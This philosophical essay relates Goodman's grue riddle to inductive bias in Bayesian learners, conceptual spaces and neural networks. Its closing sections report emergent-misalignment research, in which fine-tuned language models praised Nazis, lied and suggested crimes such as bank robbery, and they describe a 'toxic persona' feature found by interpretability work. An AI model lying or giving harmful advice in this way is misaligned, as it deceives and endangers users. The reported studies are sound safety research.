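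If some further difference lets people mean green and not grue, the puzzle about meaning may have a solution. But Dorst argues that this difference could then separate the two predicates by itself, so entrenchment would not be needed. Goodman could avoid the problem by counting uses of words instead of classes. The record of past use would then be clear, but it would only support continuing to say "emeralds are green" and would not settle which colour to expect. Dorst leaves open whether we should accept the arguments that lead to this point. The objection seems to show that entrenchment cannot be the only thing that separates green from grue. Entrenchment could still be a useful sign of some other difference.

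### Learning from bags of marbles

Overhypotheses have had more influence as a method of learning. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, describe a learner that assigns probabilities at two levels at once. It estimates the proportion of each colour in each bag at the lower level, and how uniform the bags in the stack tend to be at the upper level.

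A number α represents how mixed the bags are. If α is close to 0, nearly every bag is almost all one colour. If α is large, every bag has about the same mixture as the stack as a whole. Suppose that half of the marbles in the stack are black and the rest white. If b of the first n marbles from a bag were black, the probability that the next one is black is

(α/2 + b) / (α + n).

After a learner draws a single black marble from a new bag, the probability that the next one is also black is about 95% if α is 0.1 and 55% if α is 10. Suppose the learner considers only these two values, treats them as equally likely at first, and draws two marbles from each of several other bags. The two marbles from a bag match with these same probabilities, so each matching pair multiplies the odds that α is 0.1 by 1.75, and each mixed pair divides them by 10.

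| Pairs from earlier bags | Odds of α = 0.1 over α = 10 | Probability that the next marble from the new bag is black, after one black marble |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 75% |
| 5 matching | 16 to 1 | 93% |
| 10 matching | 269 to 1 | 95% |
| 5 matching, 1 mixed | 1.6 to 1 | 80% |

The earlier bags change the prediction even though they contain none of the new bag's marbles. The full model considers every positive value of α and also learns the overall mixture of colours. Given ten all-black bags, ten all-white ones and a single black marble from a new bag, it predicted that 99% of the new bag was black. A version that could not learn about bags in general predicted 75%, whatever the earlier bags contained. Kemp and colleagues also found that the best way to teach a learner that bags are uniform, using only 64 marbles, is to show it two from each of 32 bags. One marble from each of 64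 bags would teach it nothing about uniformity.

With several properties, the model learns a separate α for each, and so learns which to project. In a 1983 experiment, Nisbett and colleagues asked people to imagine meeting one member of an unfamiliar tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese. People concluded that most of the tribe had brown skin, but not that most were obese. The model made similar judgements after it was given data on 20 other tribes, where members of the same tribe shared a skin colour but varied in obesity.

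Young children can learn what to project in a similar way. Smith and colleagues (2002) taught 17-month-olds names for four kinds of object, using two examples of each that had the same shape but different colours, textures and sizes. Eight weeks later, the children saw a new kind of object and chose which of three others belonged with it. They chose the one with the same shape 70% of the time, and 65% in a repeat of the experiment, where chance was 33%. Kemp and colleagues' model also chose the same shape. However, children who saw the objects without hearing names did not extend the preference to new kinds. The model does not predict this if the children understood which objects belonged together.

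The model can learn to project colour or shape only because its designers represented objects by their colours and shapes. Grue speakers would use another dimension, which Ullian called "schmolor", by which two grue things match. Suppose people empty twenty bags before t and find only green marbles in some and only blue ones in the rest. Every bag is uniform in both colour and schmolor. Still before t, someone draws one green marble from a new bag and leaves the others until after t. Those marbles will be green if the bag is uniform in colour, but blue if it is uniform in schmolor. The earlier bags support both overhypotheses equally.

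Adding another level would not remove this difficulty. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to supply the prior at the highest level, and hope to make it "simple enough to be unobjectionable". But what counts as simple depends on the language, as it does for Solomonoff's prior.

### Do language models inherit human entrenchment?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict how a text continues. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes such a model as a huge collection of probabilistic laws, inferred from the training text, that relate a sequence of words to its continuation. Human writing contains many past projections, so we would expect a model trained on it to favour "green" over "grue" when it predicts the colour of a new emerald, and a model trained on the writings of grue speakers to favour "grue".

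How often a predicate appears in a model's training text is close to its entrenchment, but not the same. Goodman counted only hypotheses that people had adopted, while training text also includes fiction, jokes and philosophical articles about grue. A model trained on those articles can repeat the standard answer about emeralds, so that answer doesn't show how the model would treat an unfamiliar predicate of the same kind.

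Several experiments bear on the question indirectly, though none described here used grue-like predicates. *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (Han, Ransom and colleagues, 2024) compares people with two OpenAI models on property induction, the task of judging whether a property of some things extends to others. GPT-4's judgements mostly resembled people's, while GPT-3.5's often did not. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports four experiments on learning rules built from logical concepts. Language models fitted human behaviour at least as well as the best Bayesian models of the task, but made different predictions about which rules people infer.

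Models may do worse when human habits can't guide them. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) tested whether models could pick up a rule from examples in their prompt. The rules came from randomly chosen machines with only three internal states, so they were simple but not selected to be familiar. The models did worse than basic programs that only match short runs of symbols. They may have relied on familiar patterns, or they may have been bad at tracking the machine's states. Newer models may do better.

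Even if a model's generalizations closely matched people's, a version of Goodman's problem would remain. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) applies the idea of projectibility to AI testing, mainly using the example of legal research. Two descriptions of a model's ability can fit every question on a test but imply different results for a request that needs current legal sources. Similarly, "projects the same properties as people" and "projects the same properties as people when the properties are familiar" could both fit the results on property induction. A test could separate them by giving a model a prompt in which an invented predicate has a long record of successful predictions, then a case where that predicate conflicts with an ordinary word.

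## Objective differences between green and grue

Dorst's argument suggests that past use cannot be the only difference between "green" and "grue", so we need to find another. Goodman's reversible definitions show that it can't lie in the form of the words. Philosophers have therefore looked for it in facts about how people apply the two predicates, which things resemble each other, and what instruments can measure. Whether each proposal succeeds depends on whether a grue speaker has to accept the facts it uses.

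### Predicates that need a date

Carnap wanted to allow only purely qualitative predicates in induction, and Goodman replied that "green" also mentions a time when we define it in terms of "grue" and "bleen". Speaks points out that Carnap's rule can be read in two ways, and neither excludes "grue" while allowing "green". If the rule excludes only words that themselves refer to a time, "grue" is allowed, because the date appears in its English definition and not in the word. If it excludes every word that we can define by referring to a time, it excludes all predicates, including "green". Carnap would need to say which of a word's possible definitions is the real one.

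The ban would also exclude useful predicates. Geologists define "Jurassic" by dates, roughly 201 to 145 million years ago. No one has found human fossils in Jurassic rocks, which is good evidence that unexamined Jurassic rocks contain none either.

A related proposal is that we can see whether a stone is green, but to know whether it is grue we also need to know whether anyone examined it before t. Suppose that after t someone hands us two green emeralds, one from an old museum collection and one fresh from a mine. They look the same, but the museum's stone is grue and the new one is bleen. Grue speakers could insist that they see grueness directly and need to know whether a stone was examined before t to work out whether it is green. Seeing grueness directly would be a remarkable ability, since their eyes would have to respond to a stone's history.

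Grue can still be observed with just a colour detector and a clock, as Luigi Scorzato says in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*. Needing a date is not in itself a defect, because "more than a century old" needs one too. The proposal also relies on an induction about eyesight, because sorting stones by greenness and by grueness would give the same results until t.

### Would the emeralds have been green anyway?

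Some properties belong to a sample only because of how people collected it. Every emerald in a sample has been examined, but nobody concludes that all emeralds have been examined. Similarly, someone who has seen only roasted coffee beans, and knows that roasting turned them brown, should not expect brown beans on the bush.

Frank Jackson argued in 1975 that "grue" fails for the same reason. He held that we may infer that other Fs are G from the Fs we have examined only if those Fs would still have been G had nobody examined them. An emerald that a jeweller examined last year and found green would still have been green if nobody had examined it before t. It would not have been grue, because a stone that nobody examines before t has to be blue to be grue. On Jackson's account, we may therefore project "green" but not "grue".

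*Gruesome Counterfactuals* (Warren, 2021) describes several versions of this condition. Jackson required people to know what the stone would have been like. Samir Okasha and Alfred Schramm required only a belief about it, and Peter Godfrey-Smith required only that the claim be true. If belief is enough, a grue speaker with the opposite belief is justified in projecting "grue".

Adina Roskies and Dorst object that grue speakers can accept the opposite claim, that the jeweller's stone would still have been grue if nobody had examined it, and so would have been blue. Warren thinks there are two ways to understand them.

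People who use "grue" may disagree with us about the world, and think that an emerald's colour depends on whether someone examines it by a certain date. Everyone accepts Goodman's reversible definitions, but this is a factual claim, and physics, chemistry and optics count against it. Warren argues that we may use this knowledge when we evaluate a newly invented predicate. This is a good answer for a scientist who already has a theory of light, but it is less helpful for a learner that has no theories yet and needs projectible predicates to build one. Warren replies that scientists reached their theories largely by looking for the best explanation of what they observed, and not only by generalizing from instances. But we would then have to say why explanations in terms of "green" are better than ones in terms of "grue".

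Alternatively, grue speakers may agree with us about the actual world but judge similarity differently. On the usual analysis, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true if, among the possible situations where A happens, B happens in those most similar to the actual one. A grue speaker may think that, among the situations where nobody examined the jeweller's stone, the most similar are those where it is blue, because it is then still grue. Warren replies that such a person no longer means what we mean by "similar" or "would", so the disagreement is only verbal. Warren may be right about "would", but the two speakers disagree about more than words, because they still expect different colours when someone opens a new mine after t, and would place different bets.

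According to *Uma alternativa contrafactual ao paradoxo 'grue'* (Arruda, 2022), Jackson also argues that there are no grue emeralds because a future emerald can be blue only until someone examines it. This argument seems to depend on a definition without a date, on which a thing is grue if it is examined and green, or unexamined and blue. On that definition, a blue stone stops being grue as soon as someone examines it. On Goodman's definition, a blue emerald first examined after t remains grue.

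### Counting shared properties

Counting the properties that two things share is the obvious neutral way to measure similarity, but it can't show that two green stones are more alike than two grue ones. Satosi Watanabe, who worked on pattern recognition, proved that this count is the same for every pair of different things. He called this the "theorem of the ugly duckling", because by this measure an ugly duckling resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other.

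Three emeralds are enough to show how this works. Emerald A is green and is examined before t. B and C are first examined after t, and B is green and C is blue. If every non-empty group of these emeralds counts as a property, there are seven properties.

| Stones in the group | A property that only they have |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | being one of the three stones |
| A and B | green |
| A and C | grue |
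| B and C | first examined after t |
| A | first examined before t |
| B | bleen |
| C | blue |

Each pair of stones shares exactly two properties, one that all three stones have and one that only that pair has. A and B are both green, A and C are both grue, and B and C were both first examined after t. Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* quotes Goodman's generalization that, among n things, any two share 2^(n−2) properties, and each has another 2^(n−2) that the other lacks.

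The absurd conclusion that everything is equally similar follows from the theorem if we also assume that there is a property for every possible predicate and that similarity depends only on how many properties two things share and how many they do not. Blumson points out that the problem arises even if things have finitely many properties, though many philosophers discuss it as if it came from things having infinitely many.

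We could try to avoid the conclusion by recognizing fewer properties. The philosopher David Armstrong accepted combined properties such as "green and round" but not negative ones such as "not green" or alternatives such as "green or round". Blumson argues that Armstrong's theory leaves each thing with at most one property, so that no two different things resemble each other. Blumson prefers to keep all the properties and weight them by how natural or important they are.

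If we give "green" a weight of 10 and every other property a weight of 1, A and B score 11 for similarity, and the other two pairs score 2. If we give the weight of 10 to "grue" instead, A and C score 11. The weights are therefore an inductive bias, and the theorem gives no basis for choosing them. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, treats the grue emerald and the ugly duckling as cases of one general theorem.

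### Weights from evolution

Quine thought that people are born with something like these weights. In a passage reproduced in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he calls a sense of similarity one of our "animal endowments" and says it fits nature because of natural selection, since animals that expect the wrong things to be alike tend to die before they reproduce. To us, two green emeralds look more alike than a green one and a blue one, so our inherited weights favour "green". Quine added that our standards of similarity change as we grow up, and that science eventually replaces them with standards based on its theories. Zoologists, for example, classify dolphins with cows rather than sharks, even though dolphins look more like sharks.

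Goodman objected that green and grue would have been equally useful to our ancestors, since all the cases they encountered came before t. A partial answer is that an animal that grouped things by grueness would need a mechanism to track dates and change how it grouped things at t. Until then, the mechanism would have no effect on the animal's survival, so selection would not protect the mechanism from harmful mutations. This suggests that people will still group things by greenness after t. It does not show that emeralds will stay green, and the argument relies on biology that people learned before t.

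### Natural properties

The philosopher David Lewis looked for the weights in the world instead of in people. He accepted that there is a property for every grouping of things, however odd, but held that only a small minority are "natural". Things that share a natural property really are alike in some respect. Mormann, in *Natural Predicates and Topological Structures of Conceptual Spaces*, quotes Lewis's remark that naturalness comes in degrees. The most natural properties would be those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and other properties are less natural the more complicated their definitions are in those terms. The definition of "green" is already complicated. "Grue" requires definitions of both green and blue, plus a condition about when someone examined the thing, so it is less natural still.

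Lewis's idea also suggests measuring description length in a language whose basic words name natural properties. If the laws of nature relate natural properties to each other, the regularities that continue would have short descriptions in this language. A learner that used it would then favour the right hypotheses from the start, like the learner that preferred "green" in the earlier example with two languages.

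A learner can test whether its vocabulary tracks natural properties only by making predictions and seeing whether they come true, which will expose some bad vocabularies. Some philosophers argue that the success of science, in making vaccines and sending spacecraft to other planets, would be a miracle if scientific concepts did not match real divisions in nature. This is a reasonable argument against the view that any vocabulary would have served us equally well. But if t is still in the future, a science that used "grue" could have produced the same vaccines and spacecraft, so a learner's successes so far can't rule out every grue-like alternative to its vocabulary.

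Scorzato has two other objections. First, it is hard to explain why "quark" is more natural than many grue-like concepts, except by pointing out that our best theories use it. If that is the explanation, we need to know which theories are best before we can tell which properties are natural, so naturalness cannot help us choose the theories. Second, a hypothesis can be implausible even if all its predicates are natural. For example, someone could propose a crude general law and add a long list of exceptions to make it fit the data.

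### Natural properties as convex regions

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed a geometric test for natural properties in *Induction, Conceptual Spaces and AI* (1990). He thought that earlier theories of induction had failed because they started from a given language, and that AI systems that represent knowledge in sentences would face the same problem. He started instead from "quality dimensions", such as temperature, weight or hue. These dimensions form a conceptual space, in which each point is a possible combination of qualities and each property is a region.

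Gärdenfors proposed that a property is natural only if its region is convex, meaning that every point between any two points in the region is also in it. For temperature, "between 10 and 20 degrees" is convex. "Below 10 or above 30 degrees" is not, because it includes 5 and 35 but not 20, which lies between them. Convex regions also suit the way people learn from examples. If a learner remembers one typical shade for each colour word and applies the word to every shade closer to that one than to the typical shade of any other word, the resulting regions are convex in an ordinary flat space.

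We can apply the test to "grue" by using wavelength as one dimension and the date of first examination as the other. Here t is the start of 2030, wavelengths from 450 to 495 nanometres count as blue, and those from 495 to 570 count as green.

| Point | Wavelength | Date of first examination | Green? | Grue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stone | 500 nm | January 2026 | yes | yes |
| Second stone | 470 nm | January 2032 | no | yes |
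| Halfway between them | 485 nm | January 2029 | no | no |

The first two stones are grue, but a stone halfway between them would be blue and examined before t, which makes it bleen. The region for "grue" is therefore not convex, while the region for "green" is convex because any wavelength between two green wavelengths is also green, regardless of when the stones are examined.

Mormann finds convexity unreliable even for ordinary colours. Psychologists often arrange hues in a circle, where two points have points between them in both directions. Taken literally, the definition would then make the whole circle the only convex region with more than one point. Counting only the points on the shorter route doesn't work for opposite colours, such as yellow and violet, because both routes are the same length. Adding dimensions also changes which regions are convex. If we include saturation, the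 circle becomes the edge of a disk, and the range of hues from blue to green is no longer convex, because the straight line between its ends passes through paler colours inside the disk.

Mormann therefore suggests a test that does not depend on distances. A region passes if it consists of every pairing of a colour from some set of colours with a date from some set of dates. "Green" passes because it pairs every green shade with every date. "Grue" fails because it includes green before t and blue after t, but not blue before t.

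### Redrawing the dimensions

Both tests depend on the choice of dimensions. We could replace the hue dimension with one that has "grue" and "bleen" where the ordinary one has "green" and "blue". "Grue" is then a straight band that runs through all dates, and "green" is the region that breaks at t. Täljedal, in *Conceptual Space and Projectibility*, draws a complete colour circle this way, including "yellet", which means yellow before t and violet afterwards. Each colour on this circle keeps the same neighbours before and after t, just as on the ordinary one, and the two circles are geometrically identical.

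Gärdenfors admitted that spaces in which "grue" is convex are easy to construct, but held that their dimensions are not natural. Täljedal objects that convexity then has no role in excluding "grue", since we reject "grue" by rejecting the dimensions that would make it convex. This objection seems right if convexity is meant to be a complete solution. The convexity test can still be useful once we have chosen the dimensions, because it excludes properties such as "below 10 or above 30 degrees". But to choose the dimensions, Gärdenfors needed something like Quine's account of how evolution shaped our senses.

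Mormann agrees that geometry alone cannot settle the matter, but denies that the choice of space is arbitrary. Switching colour spaces changes which regions count as natural, whereas switching from metres to yards changes only the numbers. Mormann recommends choosing the space that fits best with the rest of our knowledge. The human eye, for example, has three types of colour-sensitive cell, which he describes as adapted to blue, green and orange. No type is adapted to grue, so a grue speaker has to say that the green-sensitive cells respond mainly to grue before t and mainly to bleen afterwards.

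Observations made before t fit both "green" and "grue", but Mormann's argument makes the grue hypothesis harder to defend. Someone who predicts that new emeralds will be blue also has to explain how this fits with what we know about light, crystals and eyes. Mormann considers this strong evidence against "grue", though he allows that new knowledge could change which properties we regard as natural.

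Täljedal also argues that many projectible predicates are not convex. We have excellent evidence that all people are mortal, but if we plot being alive or dead against time, "mortal" describes a path that starts in one state and ends in the other, much as "grue" does. "Fragile" has a similar shape if we plot whole and broken against the strength of an impact. These examples also depend on the choice of dimensions. On the dimension of breaking strength, "fragile" covers everything that breaks below a certain force, which is a convex region. "Mortal" is convex on the dimension of lifespan, since any lifespan between two finite ones is also finite. So these examples do not refute Gärdenfors, but they show that we can often make a predicate convex by choosing suitable dimensions, which is also the problem with "grue".

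### A whole theory in one equation

Scorzato restricts convexity to measurements and uses it to decide which language to measure simplicity in. The argument begins with a trick that can make any theory look simple. Suppose a theory consists of two laws, that force equals mass times acceleration (F = ma) and that voltage equals current times resistance (V = IR). We can define a new quantity:

Ξ = (F − ma)² + (V − IR)²

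A square is never negative, so Ξ is zero exactly when both laws hold, and the whole theory becomes "Ξ = 0". We can add as many laws as we like, or a list of absurd exceptions, and the theory will still be "Ξ = 0" in a language where Ξ is a basic word. Counting kinds of object instead of laws doesn't help, because we can merge all the kinds into one in the same way. "Grue" is a small example, since it describes green stones and blue stones with a single word.

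Scorzato's solution requires a theory to list the quantities that people can measure directly, and how precisely. A direct measurement gives a central value and a convex range of error around it. A thermometer may show 20 degrees, give or take 1, but a single direct reading never means "either about 20 degrees or about 30". Defining Ξ does not guarantee that anyone can measure it directly with a convex range of error.

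Two statements of a theory count as equivalent only if they are logically equivalent and people can measure the same things with the same precision under both. If someone replaced the standard metre with the length of their own foot, for example, the laws of physics would stay the same but measurements would become less precise, so the result would not be an equivalent theory. Scorzato defines the "epistemic complexity" of a theory as the length of the shortest equivalent statement of its assumptions. "Ξ = 0" is generally not an equivalent statement, so it doesn't count as the shortest one.

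"Grue" is hard to apply to emeralds first examined very close to t. Suppose t is midnight, the clock is accurate to within a minute, and a stone first examined at about midnight has a wavelength between 525 and 535 nanometres. In terms of colour and time, the possible results form a single rectangle. In terms of grue and time, they split into two parts, because the stone is grue if it was first examined before midnight and bleen if it was first examined after. A convex range covering both parts would also include possibilities such as "bleen before midnight", which would mean a blue stone and so contradict the colour measurement. If we kept only one part, we would be claiming to know the time more precisely than we do.

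### Could someone build a grue detector?

A grue speaker could reply that an instrument might measure grueness directly. Scorzato considers a device that internally measures colour and time and displays "grue" or "bleen". Its range of error still splits at t. A device with wider ranges of error is easy to build but less accurate than ordinary instruments. A device that matched their accuracy and had convex ranges would have to respond to an undiscovered physical quantity. The grue theory would need this quantity in addition to colour, because it must also describe other things that would stay green after t. It would therefore need more assumptions than the ordinary theory.

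The grue speaker could avoid this by claiming that everything green becomes blue at t and everything blue becomes green. But Scorzato says that this theory would just be the ordinary one with its terms renamed, so it would not be a rival account of emeralds.

Grue is also hard to apply in practice long after t. Suppose someone finds a box of green emeralds with no record of when anyone first examined them. We can't determine whether they are grue or bleen by measuring their colour, however precisely. People could have kept the necessary records, but they had no reason to. Past theories influence what people record, and so affect which predicates we can use later. Scorzato sees some truth in Goodman's idea of entrenchment here, although he does not think we should prefer older theories just because they are older.

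The same problem affects predicates that have nothing to do with colour. Scorzato uses the satirical theory that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist and that everyone who claims to have lived there is lying. We might ordinarily assume that people lie less than 1% of the time, and the conspiracy theory has to add an exception. Its supporters can hide the exception by defining "Ξ-people" as everyone except those who claim to have lived in Bielefeld, and saying that Ξ-people lie less than 1% of the time. But to use "Ξ-people" throughout science and history with no loss of accuracy, they would need to know whether each person in every survey and historical document had claimed to have lived in Bielefeld, and nobody has collected that information.

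Scorzato's proposal is the most precise of these attempts to separate "green" from "grue", but it may still depend partly on language. Suppose a language has no word for grue but has a built-in operation that takes a colour and a date and returns "yes" for grue things. The grue hypothesis is then short, even though the only measured quantities are colour and time. Scorzato requires a theory's assumptions to include all the mathematics it needs, so the rule for this operation would add to the length. But we have to state that rule using other operations, and the total length depends on which of those we can use without stating their rules too.

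The proposal also relies on facts about instruments. Scorzato treats claims about what we can measure as part of each theory, to be tested with the rest of it. He aims only to describe the choices that scientists broadly agree on, and says that nobody has published a counterexample. Because he does not try to show that these choices lead to true predictions, his account gives a jeweller no reason to expect green stones after t.

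## How a network's features decide between rules that fit the same data

Scorzato's proposal describes how scientists choose between theories. A neural network also ends up with one of the many rules that fit its data, but without comparing them first. It computes each output from its input using adjustable numbers called weights, and training changes the weights until the outputs match the labels. The rule it then applies to new cases depends on which features the network can compute and how easily training can use them. We can calculate this rule exactly for a small enough model.

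### Green and grue in a linear model

Suppose a jeweller sorts stones into two trays before t, green on the right and blue on the left. A model has to learn from this where to put stones after t. Let the label be +1 for the right-hand tray and −1 for the left. Let c be +1 for a green stone and −1 for a blue one, and let g be +1 for a grue stone and −1 for a bleen one. Before t, g equals c, so the label equals both c and g. After t, g equals −c.

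The model receives two numbers for each stone, a·c and b·g, where a and b are positive constants that set the scale of each feature. Its output is

u·(a·c) + v·(b·g),

where u and v are the weights. Before t the output is (ua + vb)·c, so the model fits every label if ua + vb = 1. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this. One pair uses only colour (u = 1/a, v = 0), and another uses only grueness (u = 0, v = 1/b).

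Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes each weight in proportion to how much the change would reduce the error. Here the changes to u are proportional to a and the changes to v are proportional to b. If both weights start at zero, they therefore stay in the ratio a to b until the model fits the labels, which happens at

u = a/(a² + b²) and v = b/(a² + b²).

Of all the weights that fit, these also have the smallest u² + v². After t, the output for a green stone is (a² − b²)/(a² + b²).

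| Scale of colour (a) | Scale of grueness (b) | Weights u and v | Output for a green stone before t | Output for a green stone after t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.3 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 and 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.1 and 0.3 | 1 | −0.8 |

All four models fit the jeweller's sorting perfectly, and more stones from before t would not change any of them. After t, the first two models put green stones on the right, the third favours neither side, and the last puts them on the left. Whether a model projects colour or grueness depends only on the scales.

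The scales work like the weights on shared properties in the discussion of Watanabe's theorem. We can score the similarity of two stones by multiplying their values for each input and adding the products. If a is 3 and b is 1, two green stones, one examined before t and one after, score 9 − 1 = 8, while two grue stones examined at those times score −9 + 1 = −8. Training favours small weights, much as Solomonoff favoured short descriptions. A rule that uses only colour needs a weight of 1/3, while one that uses only grueness needs a weight of 1 to give the same output, so training favours the colour rule.

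Renaming c and g would not change the model's output, because the scales are attached to the inputs, not their names. Goodman's symmetry therefore doesn't apply to the model. But the model learns green rather than grue because of how someone prepared its inputs, and that preparation has nothing to do with emeralds.

### Features that are easy to use

In larger networks, nobody sets the scale of each feature by hand. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). They made artificial datasets with two features and varied predictivity and availability separately. One feature matched the label 90% of the time. The other was no more reliable, but they could scale its size in the input.

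When the two features were equally reliable, the networks relied more on the larger feature. When it was 64 times the size of the other but matched the label only 85% of the time, the networks still relied on it more than the best statistical classifier would. Deeper networks had a stronger bias toward the larger feature.

Linear models had almost none, which seems to conflict with the emerald example. But Hermann and colleagues' two features sometimes disagreed during training, so the data could determine the best weights at any scale, whereas colour and grueness never disagree before t.

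A standard image network trained to classify images of a coloured circle and a coloured square also relied more on whichever shape covered more of the image. In photographs of birds, shrinking the background or removing its colour made a network rely more on the bird. Because the researchers changed availability directly, these results show that it affects which feature a network uses. Outside controlled experiments, availability is harder to separate from predictivity. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a feature's measured availability rises with its correlation with the true label.

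### Programs that are short for a transformer

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) applies description length to transformers, the type of network used in most language models. The paper studies length generalization, which means solving problems longer than those in the training data. Many rules fit all the short problems but differ on longer ones, just as green and grue differ only after t.

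"What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?" conjectures that a transformer tends to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits its training data. RASP-L is a programming language in which each line corresponds to something a transformer layer can easily do. It has no loops and allows only simple operations on positions in a sequence.

For example, a short RASP-L program can copy a sequence in which every symbol is different. It finds where the latest symbol appeared before and writes the symbol that came next. Transformers trained on such sequences of up to 40 symbols copied sequences of 50 perfectly. This method fails when a sequence has only two symbols, each repeated many times, and the researchers found no short program that works. Transformers trained on those sequences also failed to copy longer ones.

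Transformers also failed to add numbers longer than those in training. Zhou and colleagues then marked each digit's position with a letter and wrote the answer backwards, so that each carry depended only on digits already written. Addition written this way has a much shorter RASP-L program. Most networks trained on numbers of more than 40 digits could then add 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry ran through the whole sum. The arithmetic was the same, so the notation must have made the difference.

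What is simple for people may not be simple for a transformer. In a task that involved finding the most common symbol in a list, writing out intermediate steps that seem natural to people made the results worse.

Zhou and colleagues offer their conjecture as a way to predict behaviour and do not claim that the networks contain these programs. One weakness is that a task counts as hard when the researchers fail to find a short program for it. But they used the conjecture to choose changes of notation that then worked, which is better evidence than an explanation after the fact. The right language also depends on the network's design. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes transformers that can repeat the same layers as many times as a problem requires. These did better on longer problems in copying, addition and parity (checking whether a sequence has an even number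 of 1s).

### Tokens and arithmetic

A language model receives text as tokens, pieces of text it treats as single units. They are the closest thing it has to a literal vocabulary. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both split long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 8302080 became 830, 208 and 0. Adding commas, as in 8,302,080, made the groups start from the right, so digits with the same place value lined up.

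On sums of numbers with seven to nine digits, the commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8%, and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators worked about as well as commas. Adding extra tokens without changing the groups did not help, so the grouping seems to be the cause. Without commas, GPT-3.5 got about 8% of sums right when the answer had more digits than either number. It usually got the first three digits right and the fourth one wrong.

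Singh and Strouse changed the prompts but not the training, so their experiment shows that tokens affect how well a model applies what it has learned, but not that they determine which rule it learns. The effect was smaller in GPT-4, and both models are now old.

### Features that people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) connects Goodman's riddle with images altered to fool a network. In one well-known case, a change too small for people to notice made a network label a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Researchers first assumed that such networks had learned from random noise in their training images.

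In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues found that networks trained only on these altered images could still classify ordinary photographs well, so the features responsible must carry real information about those photographs. When the researchers removed these features from the training data, the networks became harder to fool but less accurate.

A rule based on these features and a rule based on visible shapes mostly agree about ordinary photographs but disagree about the altered images. Buckner thinks it is too quick to call the rule based on shapes obviously right, as most people would. Some birds see real colour differences in plumage that people cannot see.

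The features could also be artifacts, which are useful for prediction but come from the method of observation. Lens flare in a photograph, for example, shows where the light was but is not part of the scene. Buckner suggests testing whether we can change the world by acting on a feature. If acting on a pattern in a protein changes how the protein folds, the pattern is probably not just an artifact.

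### From insecure code to general malice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a language model had learned a much broader rule than its training data required. They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on a small dataset of 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws and did not mention them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment".

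At least two rules fit the training data: "write insecure code" and "behave maliciously". They agree on the coding requests but differ on almost everything else. Models trained on a second dataset, in which users asked for insecure code for educational purposes, did not become misaligned on the original test questions. The flaws in the code were therefore not enough to cause misalignment, and what they implied about the assistant that wrote them also mattered.

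Other researchers have found the effect in many models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning the open model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied the effect at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each question had a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set of answers and tested the copies on 44 questions on other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. All the sets of wrong answers produced broad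 misalignment, and none of the sets of correct answers did.

Misalignment also appeared when Wang and colleagues trained the model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, in which a model receives only a score for each answer. Because a score contains much less information than a written answer, they think the result suggests that the model already had a representation of general misbehaviour, which training only had to strengthen.

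### The features behind it

Wang and colleagues looked for this representation with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks down a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Their autoencoder had 2.1 million features. Such features may not match human concepts, but people can examine the texts that activate each one most strongly.

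The researchers selected the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most after fine-tuning on wrong answers. They then "steered" the model with each feature by adding it to the model's activations while the model answered questions. Ten features had especially strong effects. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others were active on sarcasm and satirical bad advice.

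Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers without fine-tuning. Subtracting it from the misaligned models improved their answers. These experiments show that the feature can cause misaligned behaviour. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports similar experiments on smaller Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, where manipulating features that fine-tuning had changed also altered the models' behaviour.

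Other results in Wang and colleagues' study are only correlations. The increase in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The feature also increased when only 5% of the training data was bad, before the models gave any misaligned answers on the test, so it could be a useful warning sign.

Steering changes a model that has already been trained, so it can't show why training led to the broad rule and not the narrow one. Wang and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A model learns about many kinds of character, including malicious ones, from its original training text. Strengthening a malicious character reduces the training error by making bad car advice more likely, but it also makes many other kinds of bad behavior more likely. The malicious character corresponds to a feature with a large scale in the linear example.

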